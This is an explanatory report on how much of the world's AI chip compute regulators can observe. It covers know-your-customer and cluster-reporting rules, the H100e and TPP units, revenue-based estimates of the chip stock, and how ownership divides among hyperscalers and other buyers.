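# Estimating What Share of Global AI Compute Regulators Can Observe

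## What it means for a regulator to observe AI compute

AI compute is the combined computing capacity, in operations per second, of the specialized chips that train and run artificial-intelligence models. An idle chip counts as much as a busy one. Governments that want to oversee AI are interested in the chips because someone has to make, sell, house and power them, while data and software are easy to copy. Two kinds of rule reflect this interest. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over a network, to identify its customers. Cluster reporting requires anyone who holds a large group of linked AI chips to tell a government about it.

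Both kinds of rule work only on the chips they reach. If a handful of well-known companies own most AI compute and are bound by such laws, a regulator can cover most of it by dealing with those companies. If the chips spread to hundreds of small owners, or to countries without such rules, the same law covers a smaller share each year. The share covered also depends a good deal on what "observe" means.

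### The assumption behind compute-based rules

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute suits regulation for four reasons: large installations are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, officials can count chips and determine their performance, and very few firms make them. It also states that most data centers outside China that could train large models belonged to a few cloud providers, primarily Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

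*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system of oversight that relies on the concentration of AI compute among a few large cloud providers. It is modelled partly on banking, where governments require banks to keep records, check customers' identities and act against illicit payments. Cloud providers could do something similar for AI. Each typically serves several AI developers, and its billing data already shows which of them use enough compute to matter. There are also far fewer large cloud providers than banks.

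Both papers date from early 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was in force. The order, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies with large clusters to report the clusters' existence, location and computing power to the US government. The assumption has persisted since the order was revoked, and it depends on three conditions that can fail separately. The owners must be few, known to regulators, and subject to some regulator's law. A KYC rule also requires that the people using the chips be somebody's customers.

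### Chips, clusters and their owners

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Processors in phones and laptops can also run small models, but compute-based rules generally don't cover them. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips, so builders connect them into a cluster, with links fast enough for all the chips to work on one job. A data center is the facility that houses the chips and provides their power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, so they thought such clusters would be hard to hide.

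A cluster is not always the same thing as a data center. One building can hold several clusters, and Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A rule that required reporting data centers would therefore cover somewhat different things than one that required reporting clusters.

The most important owners are the hyperscalers, which here means Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the five largest owners of computing infrastructure. Usage varies, and Heim and colleagues also count Apple and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. There are dozens of them, and CoreWeave is the largest. Universities, national laboratories and ordinary companies also own AI chips.

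The assumption that ownership of AI compute is concentrated has held up so far. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's AI hardware, estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. These figures are approximate because the data does not capture every owner, but the trend is toward the concentration that compute-based rules need.

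A KYC rule covers only part of that 71%, though, because hyperscalers keep some of their compute for their own products and research, and Meta has no cloud business at all. When a company uses its own chips, there is no customer to identify. Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape oversight by labeling its use "internal", but preventing this would require a broader duty than identifying customers.

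### Two units of measurement

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a misleading way to measure compute. Researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of one Nvidia H100, 1,979 trillion per second. ("Dense" excludes the doubled ratings that manufacturers quote for calculations in which half the values are zero.) A thousand of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2,300 H100e, while a thousand of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal about 660.

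US export law measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, introduced TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". An H100's TPP for 8-bit operations is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit operations because the chip runs them half as fast. A cluster's aggregate TPP is the sum over its chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule on renting out compute that BIS issued in November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. That is roughly 758 H100s.

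The two units rank most chips similarly, because a chip can usually process twice as many numbers when they are half as long. The exception is chips with no 8-bit mode. Epoch uses the 16-bit rate for these, so a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits would count as only half an H100e despite having the same TPP as an H100. Both units use a chip's specified performance, which can differ quite a bit from its performance on real workloads.

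### Four degrees of observation

A regulator can know that a chip exists, who owns it, where it is, who uses it, and what they use it for. The regulator learns each of these from different evidence.

Existence is the easiest to observe, at least in total, because chipmakers publish revenue and analysts and journalists report on volumes and prices. But Nvidia, for instance, records a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so a regulator can be fairly sure that a chip exists without knowing who will run it. Tracking individual chips would require something like the international registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss, in which makers and resellers would record every transfer.

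Ownership of AI chips can be unclear, because a data-center developer or outside investors may own part of the equipment through a joint venture. Epoch AI therefore assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, without applying a strict legal test. This is good enough for studying who controls the world's compute, but a regulator has the harder task of identifying the specific legal person who bears a duty under the law.

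A data center's location determines which government can physically inspect it. American hyperscalers commonly build abroad, so a company's headquarters doesn't show where its chips are, and Epoch's ownership data does not cover the country where chips are located. Satellite images can find large data centers, but Sastry and colleagues point out that most of those hold general-purpose machines rather than AI chips, and that some sites may be underground or inside other industrial buildings.

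Use is the hardest to observe, and it is also what most of the policy is meant to address, since anyone worried about dangerous models wants to know who is training them. A list of chip owners would barely include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, because cloud partners own virtually all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Ownership by a hyperscaler doesn't show that compute is used for the most advanced models either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that much of hyperscalers' compute serves other purposes. Even for Project Rainier, a very large Amazon campus in Indiana, Epoch infers from press reports that Anthropic is the main user.

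Knowing a user's name does not reveal what the user is doing, either. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell from billing records and basic technical data how much compute a job has consumed, and whether it is training a model or serving one to the public. They think the provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

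A regulator can have a later one of these four kinds of information without having an earlier one. For example, a satellite photograph may show the location of a site whose owner is unclear, and a press release may identify a user but not the location of the chips.

### A rented cluster

Suppose a fictional Texas neocloud, Alder Compute, buys 2,000 H100s and installs them in a leased data hall in Norway. It rents the whole cluster for a year to a reseller in Ireland. The reseller rents it to a developer in Brazil, who trains a large model on it, and all of this can happen without wrongdoing.

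A US official with access to Nvidia's sales records would know that the chips exist and that Alder bought them. The official could estimate the cluster's size at 2,000 H100e, or about 31.7 million TPP. Export paperwork might also give the Norwegian address as of the day of shipment. None of these documents name the Brazilian developer, and Alder itself may know only the reseller. Alder's engineers could notice that the chips run at full capacity for weeks with little internet traffic. That suggests training, because serving a model to the public needs a constant flow of requests, but the engineers still would not know whose model it was. The cluster would therefore be fully observed in a census of chip owners but missing from a register of who is training large models.

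According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips in the mid-2020s, but they appeared able to rent time on them on a large scale in Southeast Asian data centers. Trade figures showed that the chips were in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, but not who was using them. The article bases its argument on the timing of the rise in imports rather than on customer records.

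### What outsiders estimate, what the law reaches and what arrives

The claim that regulators can see most AI compute might be about what researchers can work out, what officials are legally entitled to learn, or what officials have actually been told. The share of compute that counts as visible could differ widely among these three meanings.

Outside estimates draw on company disclosures, analysts and the press. Anyone can read them, including officials, and they are the only source for some totals. But they have wide error ranges, and an official would have little basis for opening a case against a company solely on a statistical estimate of how many chips it has.

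A regulator's legal reach can change suddenly, even if no chips move. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. On that reading, the law covered exporting a chip but not renting it out afterwards. The new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), covers some large rentals. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already covered them, so the date of the change is open to argument.

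A regulator may be entitled to information that it does not yet have. Heim and colleagues distinguish records a provider keeps from reports it must submit. The records stay with the company until an official with legal authority, such as a warrant, asks for them, which requires the official to suspect something first. The November 2026 rule uses both. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, while American-headquartered companies receiving chips in five named countries must report every month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

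An announced reporting duty may also produce no reports for a long time. According to FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*, BIS proposed in September 2024 that leading AI developers and cloud providers report on their models and clusters, after running a pilot survey earlier that year. The survey collected some answers, but the proposal would bind nobody until BIS made it final. Reports that do arrive can be incomplete or wrong, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves.

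A useful figure for the observed share therefore has to specify a regulator, a fact, and a channel. The observed share is the fraction of the installed stock (all AI chips delivered and still usable at a given date) about which that regulator can learn that fact through that channel. BIS can learn from sales records who owns Alder's cluster but not who its end user is, so the cluster counts toward the observed share for owners but not for end users.

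### What an estimate needs

Six inputs go into such a figure:

- the total stock of AI chips, in H100e, which is what the share is a share of;
- ownership, meaning how that stock divides among hyperscalers, neoclouds, Chinese companies and everyone else;
- location, by country, since a regulator's powers over a site depend on where it stands;
- cluster size, because reporting duties apply only above a threshold and leave smaller clusters out;
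- legal reach, or which owners, sites and customers a regulator's rules bind, and what those rules let it learn about them;
- compliance, which is how much of the information due under the rules arrives, and how much of it is true.

Researchers can put error ranges on the stock of AI chips and, with more difficulty, on ownership, location and cluster size. Estimating legal reach requires interpreting legal texts, and lawyers disagree about how to read them. Compliance is nearly impossible to measure from outside the agency that receives the reports. These inputs are probably not independent, because an owner whom researchers struggle to trace is also likely to file no reports. Gaps in the researchers' data and in the agency's reports will therefore tend to involve the same chips.

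## Counting the world's AI chips

Any error in the estimated total stock of AI chips affects every estimate of the share regulators can observe. If researchers miss a fifth of the world's compute, the estimated share will be 25% higher than the true share. Without a registry of individual chips, researchers mostly estimate the number of chips by dividing a chipmaker's revenue by the price of a chip.

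### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the compute that Epoch AI has counted, so its accounts matter most. Every quarter, Nvidia reports its data-center revenue, split into "compute" (mostly chips and servers) and networking equipment. Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% from the compute figure for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia told investors about which products were selling. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e. It then adds up all models and quarters since the start of 2022 to get Nvidia's part of the stock.

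Take Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion, and if 97% of that was hardware, chips and servers brought in $99.2 billion. Nvidia reported $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation in the last quarter. About 13% came from the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down so that it could legally sell it in China. The rest came from the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. With prices near the middle of Epoch's ranges, the calculation looks like this:

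| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| All | $99.2 billion | | 4.03 million | | 3.58 million |

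This simplified calculation comes very close to the 2.67 million H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's data for calendar 2024. The data includes only about 200,000 B200s for that year, because Nvidia's last fiscal quarter runs into late January and Epoch assumes that sales are spread evenly within a quarter.

Blackwell accounted for 11% of revenue and 21% of compute, while the H20 accounted for 13% of revenue and under 5% of compute. The compute estimate therefore depends considerably on how revenue is divided among chip models. If $5 billion of the revenue attributed to Hopper actually came from Blackwell, the year's total would be about 165,000 H100e higher, or nearly 5%.

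Chip prices are harder to determine than revenue. Epoch AI found reported 2024 prices for the H100 ranging from $20,000 to $40,000, and it wasn't always clear whether a price covered the chip alone or its share of a complete server. Nvidia sells some chips inside servers, so part of its revenue pays for other components. Epoch settled on a range of $25,000 to $32,000. The Hopper row in the table becomes 3.01 million chips at the lower price and 2.35 million at the higher one.

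The one good check on these estimates is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In late 2025 he gave figures showing that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. Converted to H100e, Huang's numbers come to about 11.6 million and the model's to about 10.7 million, so the model would be roughly 7% too low if his numbers were exact. That is a close match for a method that depends on press reports about prices, but the check isn't fully independent, because Epoch adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to the disclosure. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, whereas Epoch's split implies about $126 billion. Epoch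 lists possible reasons for the difference, including rounding and server sales, but doesn't resolve it.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Google doesn't disclose how many it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing Google's estimated spending by an estimated price per chip. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, and roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, was probably from custom AI chips. Epoch attributes around $12 billion of this to Google. To estimate the price, Epoch adds up the cost of a TPU's silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% margin Broadcom would charge $5,000 / 0.4 = $12,500. Epoch's median estimate is $12,000.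 One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50% more chips than at Epoch's median.

Errors in estimating Google's spending disproportionately affect the world total because Google pays so little per chip. A TPUv6e costs Google about $4,100 and provides 0.93 H100e. A billion dollars therefore buys about 226,000 H100e in TPUv6e chips, compared with about 68,000 H100e in Blackwell chips.

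Dividing Broadcom's revenue by customer is also getting harder. When Google and Meta were its only big customers for custom chips, Epoch could subtract Meta's disclosed spending and assign the rest to Google. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping a chip for OpenAI, and according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom expected to start shipping to two more customers in late 2026.

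Amazon installs its Trainium chips in its own data centers and rents them out, so analysts can't estimate their number from chip sales. Epoch AI initially used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large campuses in Indiana and Mississippi held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then scaled this up using assumptions about how much of Amazon's fleet was elsewhere, and published a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million.

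Epoch AI made this error despite a note in its data table, still there in late January 2026, that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million chips. The error was small in compute terms, about 0.7 million H100e, because a Trainium2 counts as only two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's number. As of February 2026, it left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, and its estimate for the older Amazon chips produced in 2024 ranged from 200,000 to a million.

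AMD reports revenue for a data-center division that sells both ordinary processors and AI chips. It has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, including more than $1 billion in the second quarter, and Epoch interpolates between such statements. For 2025, Epoch assumes that AI chips made up between 25% and 53% of the division's revenue, depending on the quarter. The range is wide, but AMD accounts for only about 5% of the H100e in Epoch's data for the first three quarters of 2025.

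Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines other analysts' counts, which differ widely for 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips in total, possibly counting only those made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, which gives the most detail, and arrives at 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers convert to roughly 390,000 H100e and the Commerce Department's to at most about 150,000, so the interval is narrower than the spread of its sources' estimates. Epoch warns in its data that the ranges for Huawei's unit counts are "relatively unprincipled".

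Sales by Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, are easier to estimate because its annual report gives the number of units it sold. After subtracting cheap chips for small devices, Epoch gets about 110,000 AI chips for 2025, or fewer than 30,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ranks the Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and the estimates for Amazon's Trainium as the least. After Amazon's disclosure, the Huawei estimates are probably the least reliable among those for the large makers, because neither reported revenue nor a company disclosure constrains them.

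### How large the stock is

Epoch AI announced on 8 January 2026 that global AI compute had reached a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* described the new database as the most complete public picture of the world's AI compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to install.

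The increase from 15 to 20 million mostly reflects company financial results that became available later. In January, Epoch AI had Nvidia's and Broadcom's results only up to around the end of October. Its quarterly data add up to about 16.5 million H100e by the end of September 2025. A fourth quarter like the third would add nearly 4 million, and the Trainium correction would subtract 0.7 million.

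There are two ways to estimate the stock in mid-2026. The first starts from the same rows, which add up to 12.6 million H100e by the end of June 2025, or about 12.2 million after the Trainium correction. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year, which would make it about 32 million H100e. The second starts from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and assumes that each quarter of 2026 added 2.5 times as much as the same quarter of 2025, which gives about 34 million. The two estimates share most of their data, so their agreement mainly shows that Epoch's figures are consistent with one another. Both imply that the stock grew by more than half between the end of 2025 and mid-2026.

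Chip totals quickly become outdated. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues), an August 2026 news report, cited Epoch AI for about 20 million AI chips in data centers "today", but that looks like the end-2025 figure. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

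### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. In one, computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In the other, quarterly additions to capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

It would be natural to assume that one rate describes the stock and the other describes sales. Epoch AI does present the 3.3 as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter. Both rates therefore describe sales, and they differ because they cover different years. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just as demand took off. A trend that starts in 2022 includes that surge, and one that starts in 2024 leaves it out. (An older Epoch AI estimate of 2.3 times a year since 2019 covered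 only Nvidia.)

Growth in the stock lags growth in sales. Tracked sales came to about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024, and 2025 added about 13 million, so the stock nearly tripled. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much as 2025, it will add about 32 million and bring the stock to 52 million, 2.6 times its size a year earlier. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will settle toward the same rate. For mid-2026 and after, an annual growth factor of 2.5 or 2.6 is therefore a better guide than 3.3.

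Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They might only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

Growth rates are less affected than totals by consistent errors. If Epoch's prices were 10% too high in every quarter, its totals would be too low, but its growth rate would be the same. However, the 90% interval around the growth estimate of 3.3 (2.7 to 4.1) reflects only how well a straight line fits the quarterly estimates on a logarithmic scale, not the uncertainty in the estimates themselves.

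### Sources of error in the total

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's data span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction. Their width varies by maker. The interval for Nvidia's B200 in the first quarter of 2025 is 444,000 to 609,000 chips, while the interval for Google's TPUv7 in the third quarter is 24,000 to 78,000. The Trainium2 rows of January 2026, which turned out to be the least accurate, had no interval.

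The estimate for the whole stock may be off by less than a factor of two, even if the estimate for one chip in one quarter is off by that much, because unrelated errors partly cancel when added up. But many of these errors are related. If Epoch has overestimated the price of a Blackwell chip, it has probably undercounted Blackwells in every quarter since their launch.

**Installation.** Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for use, but these may not be running yet. It notes that CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between delivery and revenue in May 2025, and that this had fallen to weeks by late 2025. The gap is longer for chips that Nvidia sells to a server builder first. With a lag of two quarters, only about 12 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would have been operating.

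The lag matters this much because the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 27% a quarter. A one-quarter lag therefore means about a fifth of all the compute ever sold isn't running yet. For mid-2026, that would leave 25 to 27 million H100e in operation. The figure a regulator needs depends on the rule. A duty to report working clusters can apply only to the operating stock, so comparing reports with the amount sold would make compliance look worse than it is.

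Epoch AI leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not delivered, while its TPU estimates reflect what Broadcom has produced. Cambricon's figures give an idea of the gap between production and sales. It made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Chips in a server builder's warehouse are harder to exclude because Nvidia has already booked them as revenue.

**Retirement.** Epoch doesn't subtract failed or scrapped chips, though it thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. Its data includes about 0.3 million H100e from 2022 and about 1.6 million in total through the end of 2023. Removing all 1.6 million would lower the total for the end of 2025 by only 8%. The count also omits chips sold before 2022, which offsets some of the overcount. Retirements would matter more if growth slowed, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the stock.

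**Missing chipmakers.** Epoch AI covers six chip designers and believes that all others make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The others include Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch reasons partly that it would have heard of any other company operating at AMD's scale, which is reasonable but informal. The estimate could also stop being true. According to MarketBeat, Broadcom expects to deploy 3 gigawatts of Meta's chips by the end of 2028 and has a commitment for 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027. For comparison, OpenAI's total computing capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

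Omitting these chips would make the total too small, but a regulator could easily find the companies that use them. Epoch also leaves out the chips in gaming computers and other consumer devices. These are far more scattered, but Epoch considers them a minor part of the total and less suited to large AI jobs.

### Checks from outside the sales data

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It calculated this figure by multiplying its own chip counts by each chip's rated power, and then by 2.5 for cooling, networking and other overhead. The figure therefore can't independently check the chip counts, since any error in the counts produces a proportional error in the power estimate. An independent check would need metered electricity consumption or power figures that the chips' owners report.

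OpenAI disclosed a figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the going rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million. The agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI used only around a tenth of the world's operating compute. The power calculation also uses the mix of chips from Epoch's Nvidia sales data, so it tests how well Epoch converts power into compute but provides little evidence of how many chips exist.

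Another approach is to count packaging capacity, which should put a ceiling on the number of AI chips. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to that memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks on production in 2025.

For Amazon, estimating from packaging supply worked better than counting from buildings. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations at the manufacturer TSMC to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI estimates shipped in 2024 gives 1.4 million, the total Amazon later disclosed. This single match may be partly luck, and the 2024 figure is derived from Amazon's total. Still, a full count of packaging and memory would probably be the most useful addition to the evidence,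 because it wouldn't depend on chip prices. Epoch already uses such supply data to help argue that the missing chipmakers are small.

Analysts could also estimate how much compute the world's AI services require and compare that with the supply. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried this for China in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. One writer added up purchases, smuggling, domestic production and remote access, and got about 2.8 million H100e. Another estimated demand without seeing the first result, and also got 2.8 million.

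The match between the supply and demand estimates is less impressive than it looks, because the demand estimate could have agreed with quite a wide range of supply estimates. The demand estimate in ChinaTalk starts from a minimum of about 558,000 H100e and divides it by 20%, the assumed share of China's fleet working at any given time. The author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100e.

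The disclosure from Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, remains the strongest check on the total. For the other chipmakers, the estimates can be no more accurate than the revenue splits and analyst reports they are based on.

### Which unit a regulator should use

All of these totals are in H100e, which measures peak 8-bit operations. The choice of measure has started to matter more. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock grew 2.6 times in 8-bit operations but 4.6 times on Epoch's new Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents are doing long tasks.

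The Russian technology site iXBT explains the index in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier context, already stored in memory, and adds about 1,000 new ones. Under this load a chip can spend much of its time moving data, so its capacity depends on the size and speed of its memory and of its links to other chips, as well as on its arithmetic. A GB300, Nvidia's late Blackwell chip in its usual server, has about 2.5 times the 8-bit operations of an H200 but eight times the modelled inference capacity. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's stock measured by operations and 73% measured by the index.

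This can change an observed share even when the law and the chips stay the same. A regulator that knew where every Blackwell chip was and nothing about any other chip would observe half of the world's AI compute by one measure and nearly three-quarters by the other. A regulator that had lost track of only older chips would likewise have a higher observed share on the index.

Operations are the better unit for legal thresholds because an owner can calculate them from a specification sheet, and US export law already uses a very similar measure, TPP. The index depends on assumptions about a typical workload, so a cluster could cross a threshold because researchers revised those assumptions. The index also only estimates performance. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that when Epoch compared it with the performance of a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached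 only about half the predicted throughput.

But H100e measures operations, which are a poor guide to how many AI agents the world's chips could run. A regulator concerned about large numbers of agents would underestimate the past year's growth if it looked only at H100e. The gap may narrow, since the improvement from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. Epoch expects each Rubin chip to have about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300.

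It would be sensible to define legal duties in terms of operations, as TPP does, and to track the index alongside them. To do both, regulators should ask owners which chip models they have and how many of each, instead of asking for a single total. They could then convert those records into either unit, or into a better one developed later.

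## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they own, so researchers have to divide the estimated world stock among the likely buyers. Epoch AI does this one chipmaker at a time. Google kept all of its TPUs through 2025 and Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, so those are easy to assign. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group, because Huawei appears to have sold very few abroad. It assigns most of AMD's chips to Meta and Microsoft, based on one research firm's estimates for 2024. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server makers.

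### Dividing up Nvidia's sales

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. It attributed about 45% to "cloud service providers" for the quarter ending in July 2024, and about 50% to "large cloud service providers" for the quarters ending in January, April and July 2025. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers".

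Epoch AI thinks these percentages look stable only because the group of companies they cover changed. Meta doesn't rent out computers, so "large cloud service providers" probably meant Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia's chief financial officer described the January 2026 group as the top five, which would include Meta. Adding Meta's purchases to the earlier figures brings the hyperscalers' share to nearly 60% for most of 2025, so the January 2026 figure was a decline.

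Nvidia's results for the quarter ending in July 2026 fit this interpretation. According to S&P Global (2026), Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was $48.7 billion, up 102% in a year, and its revenue from all other data-center customers was $40.3 billion, up 138%. These figures imply that the hyperscalers' share fell from about 59% to 55% over the year. Nvidia had put the large cloud providers' share at about 50% in the earlier quarter, and Meta would account for most of the gap between 50% and 59%.

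Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia's percentages include the chips hyperscalers buy through server makers. This is probably true, because Nvidia says in its annual report that it estimates indirect customers' purchases from order information and product specifications. If the percentages covered only direct sales, the hyperscalers would own considerably more chips than Epoch estimates.

To split the total among individual companies, Epoch AI starts from two sets of analyst estimates. Bloomberg analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead, and estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. Epoch averages the two and divides by 0.88, because data-center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue. It then adjusts the shares for 2025 so that they agree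 with what Nvidia disclosed:

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Capital spending provides a partial check. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, so their Nvidia purchases should be a plausible part of what they spend on equipment and buildings. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13% for 2025 because, if the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending. That would be odd in a year when AI was driving that spending up. But when Epoch estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check rules out large errors, but it doesn't settle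 whether 11% or 13% is right for Meta.

Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, $35 billion against $72 billion. It leases its data centers, so nearly all of that money went to computing equipment, and Epoch AI sets its share a little above half of Meta's. That share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September of that year, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies computing to OpenAI, held about 250,000 H100e. This would put about half of Oracle's purchases at its largest customer's main site, which seems about right.

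The estimates for Google and Amazon are the weakest, because both companies spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses. Epoch AI relies on press reports of large Nvidia orders to argue that neither company's share fell as low as 5% in 2025. This weakness matters less for the hyperscalers' total, which still includes any chips that Epoch wrongly assigns to Amazon instead of Google.

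### The correction for discounts

Nvidia discloses shares of revenue, but estimating ownership requires shares of chips. The two differ if big customers get a discount, because the same money then buys them more chips. Epoch AI cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that hyperscalers pay around 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do.

Suppose that ordinary customers pay a price p per chip, hyperscalers pay p(1 − d), and hyperscalers buy a fraction h of all the chips. The average price is then:

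h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing the hyperscalers' spending by this average gives too few chips, because they really paid p(1 − d). The correction is the average price divided by the price they paid:

p(1 − hd) / p(1 − d) = (1 − hd) / (1 − d)

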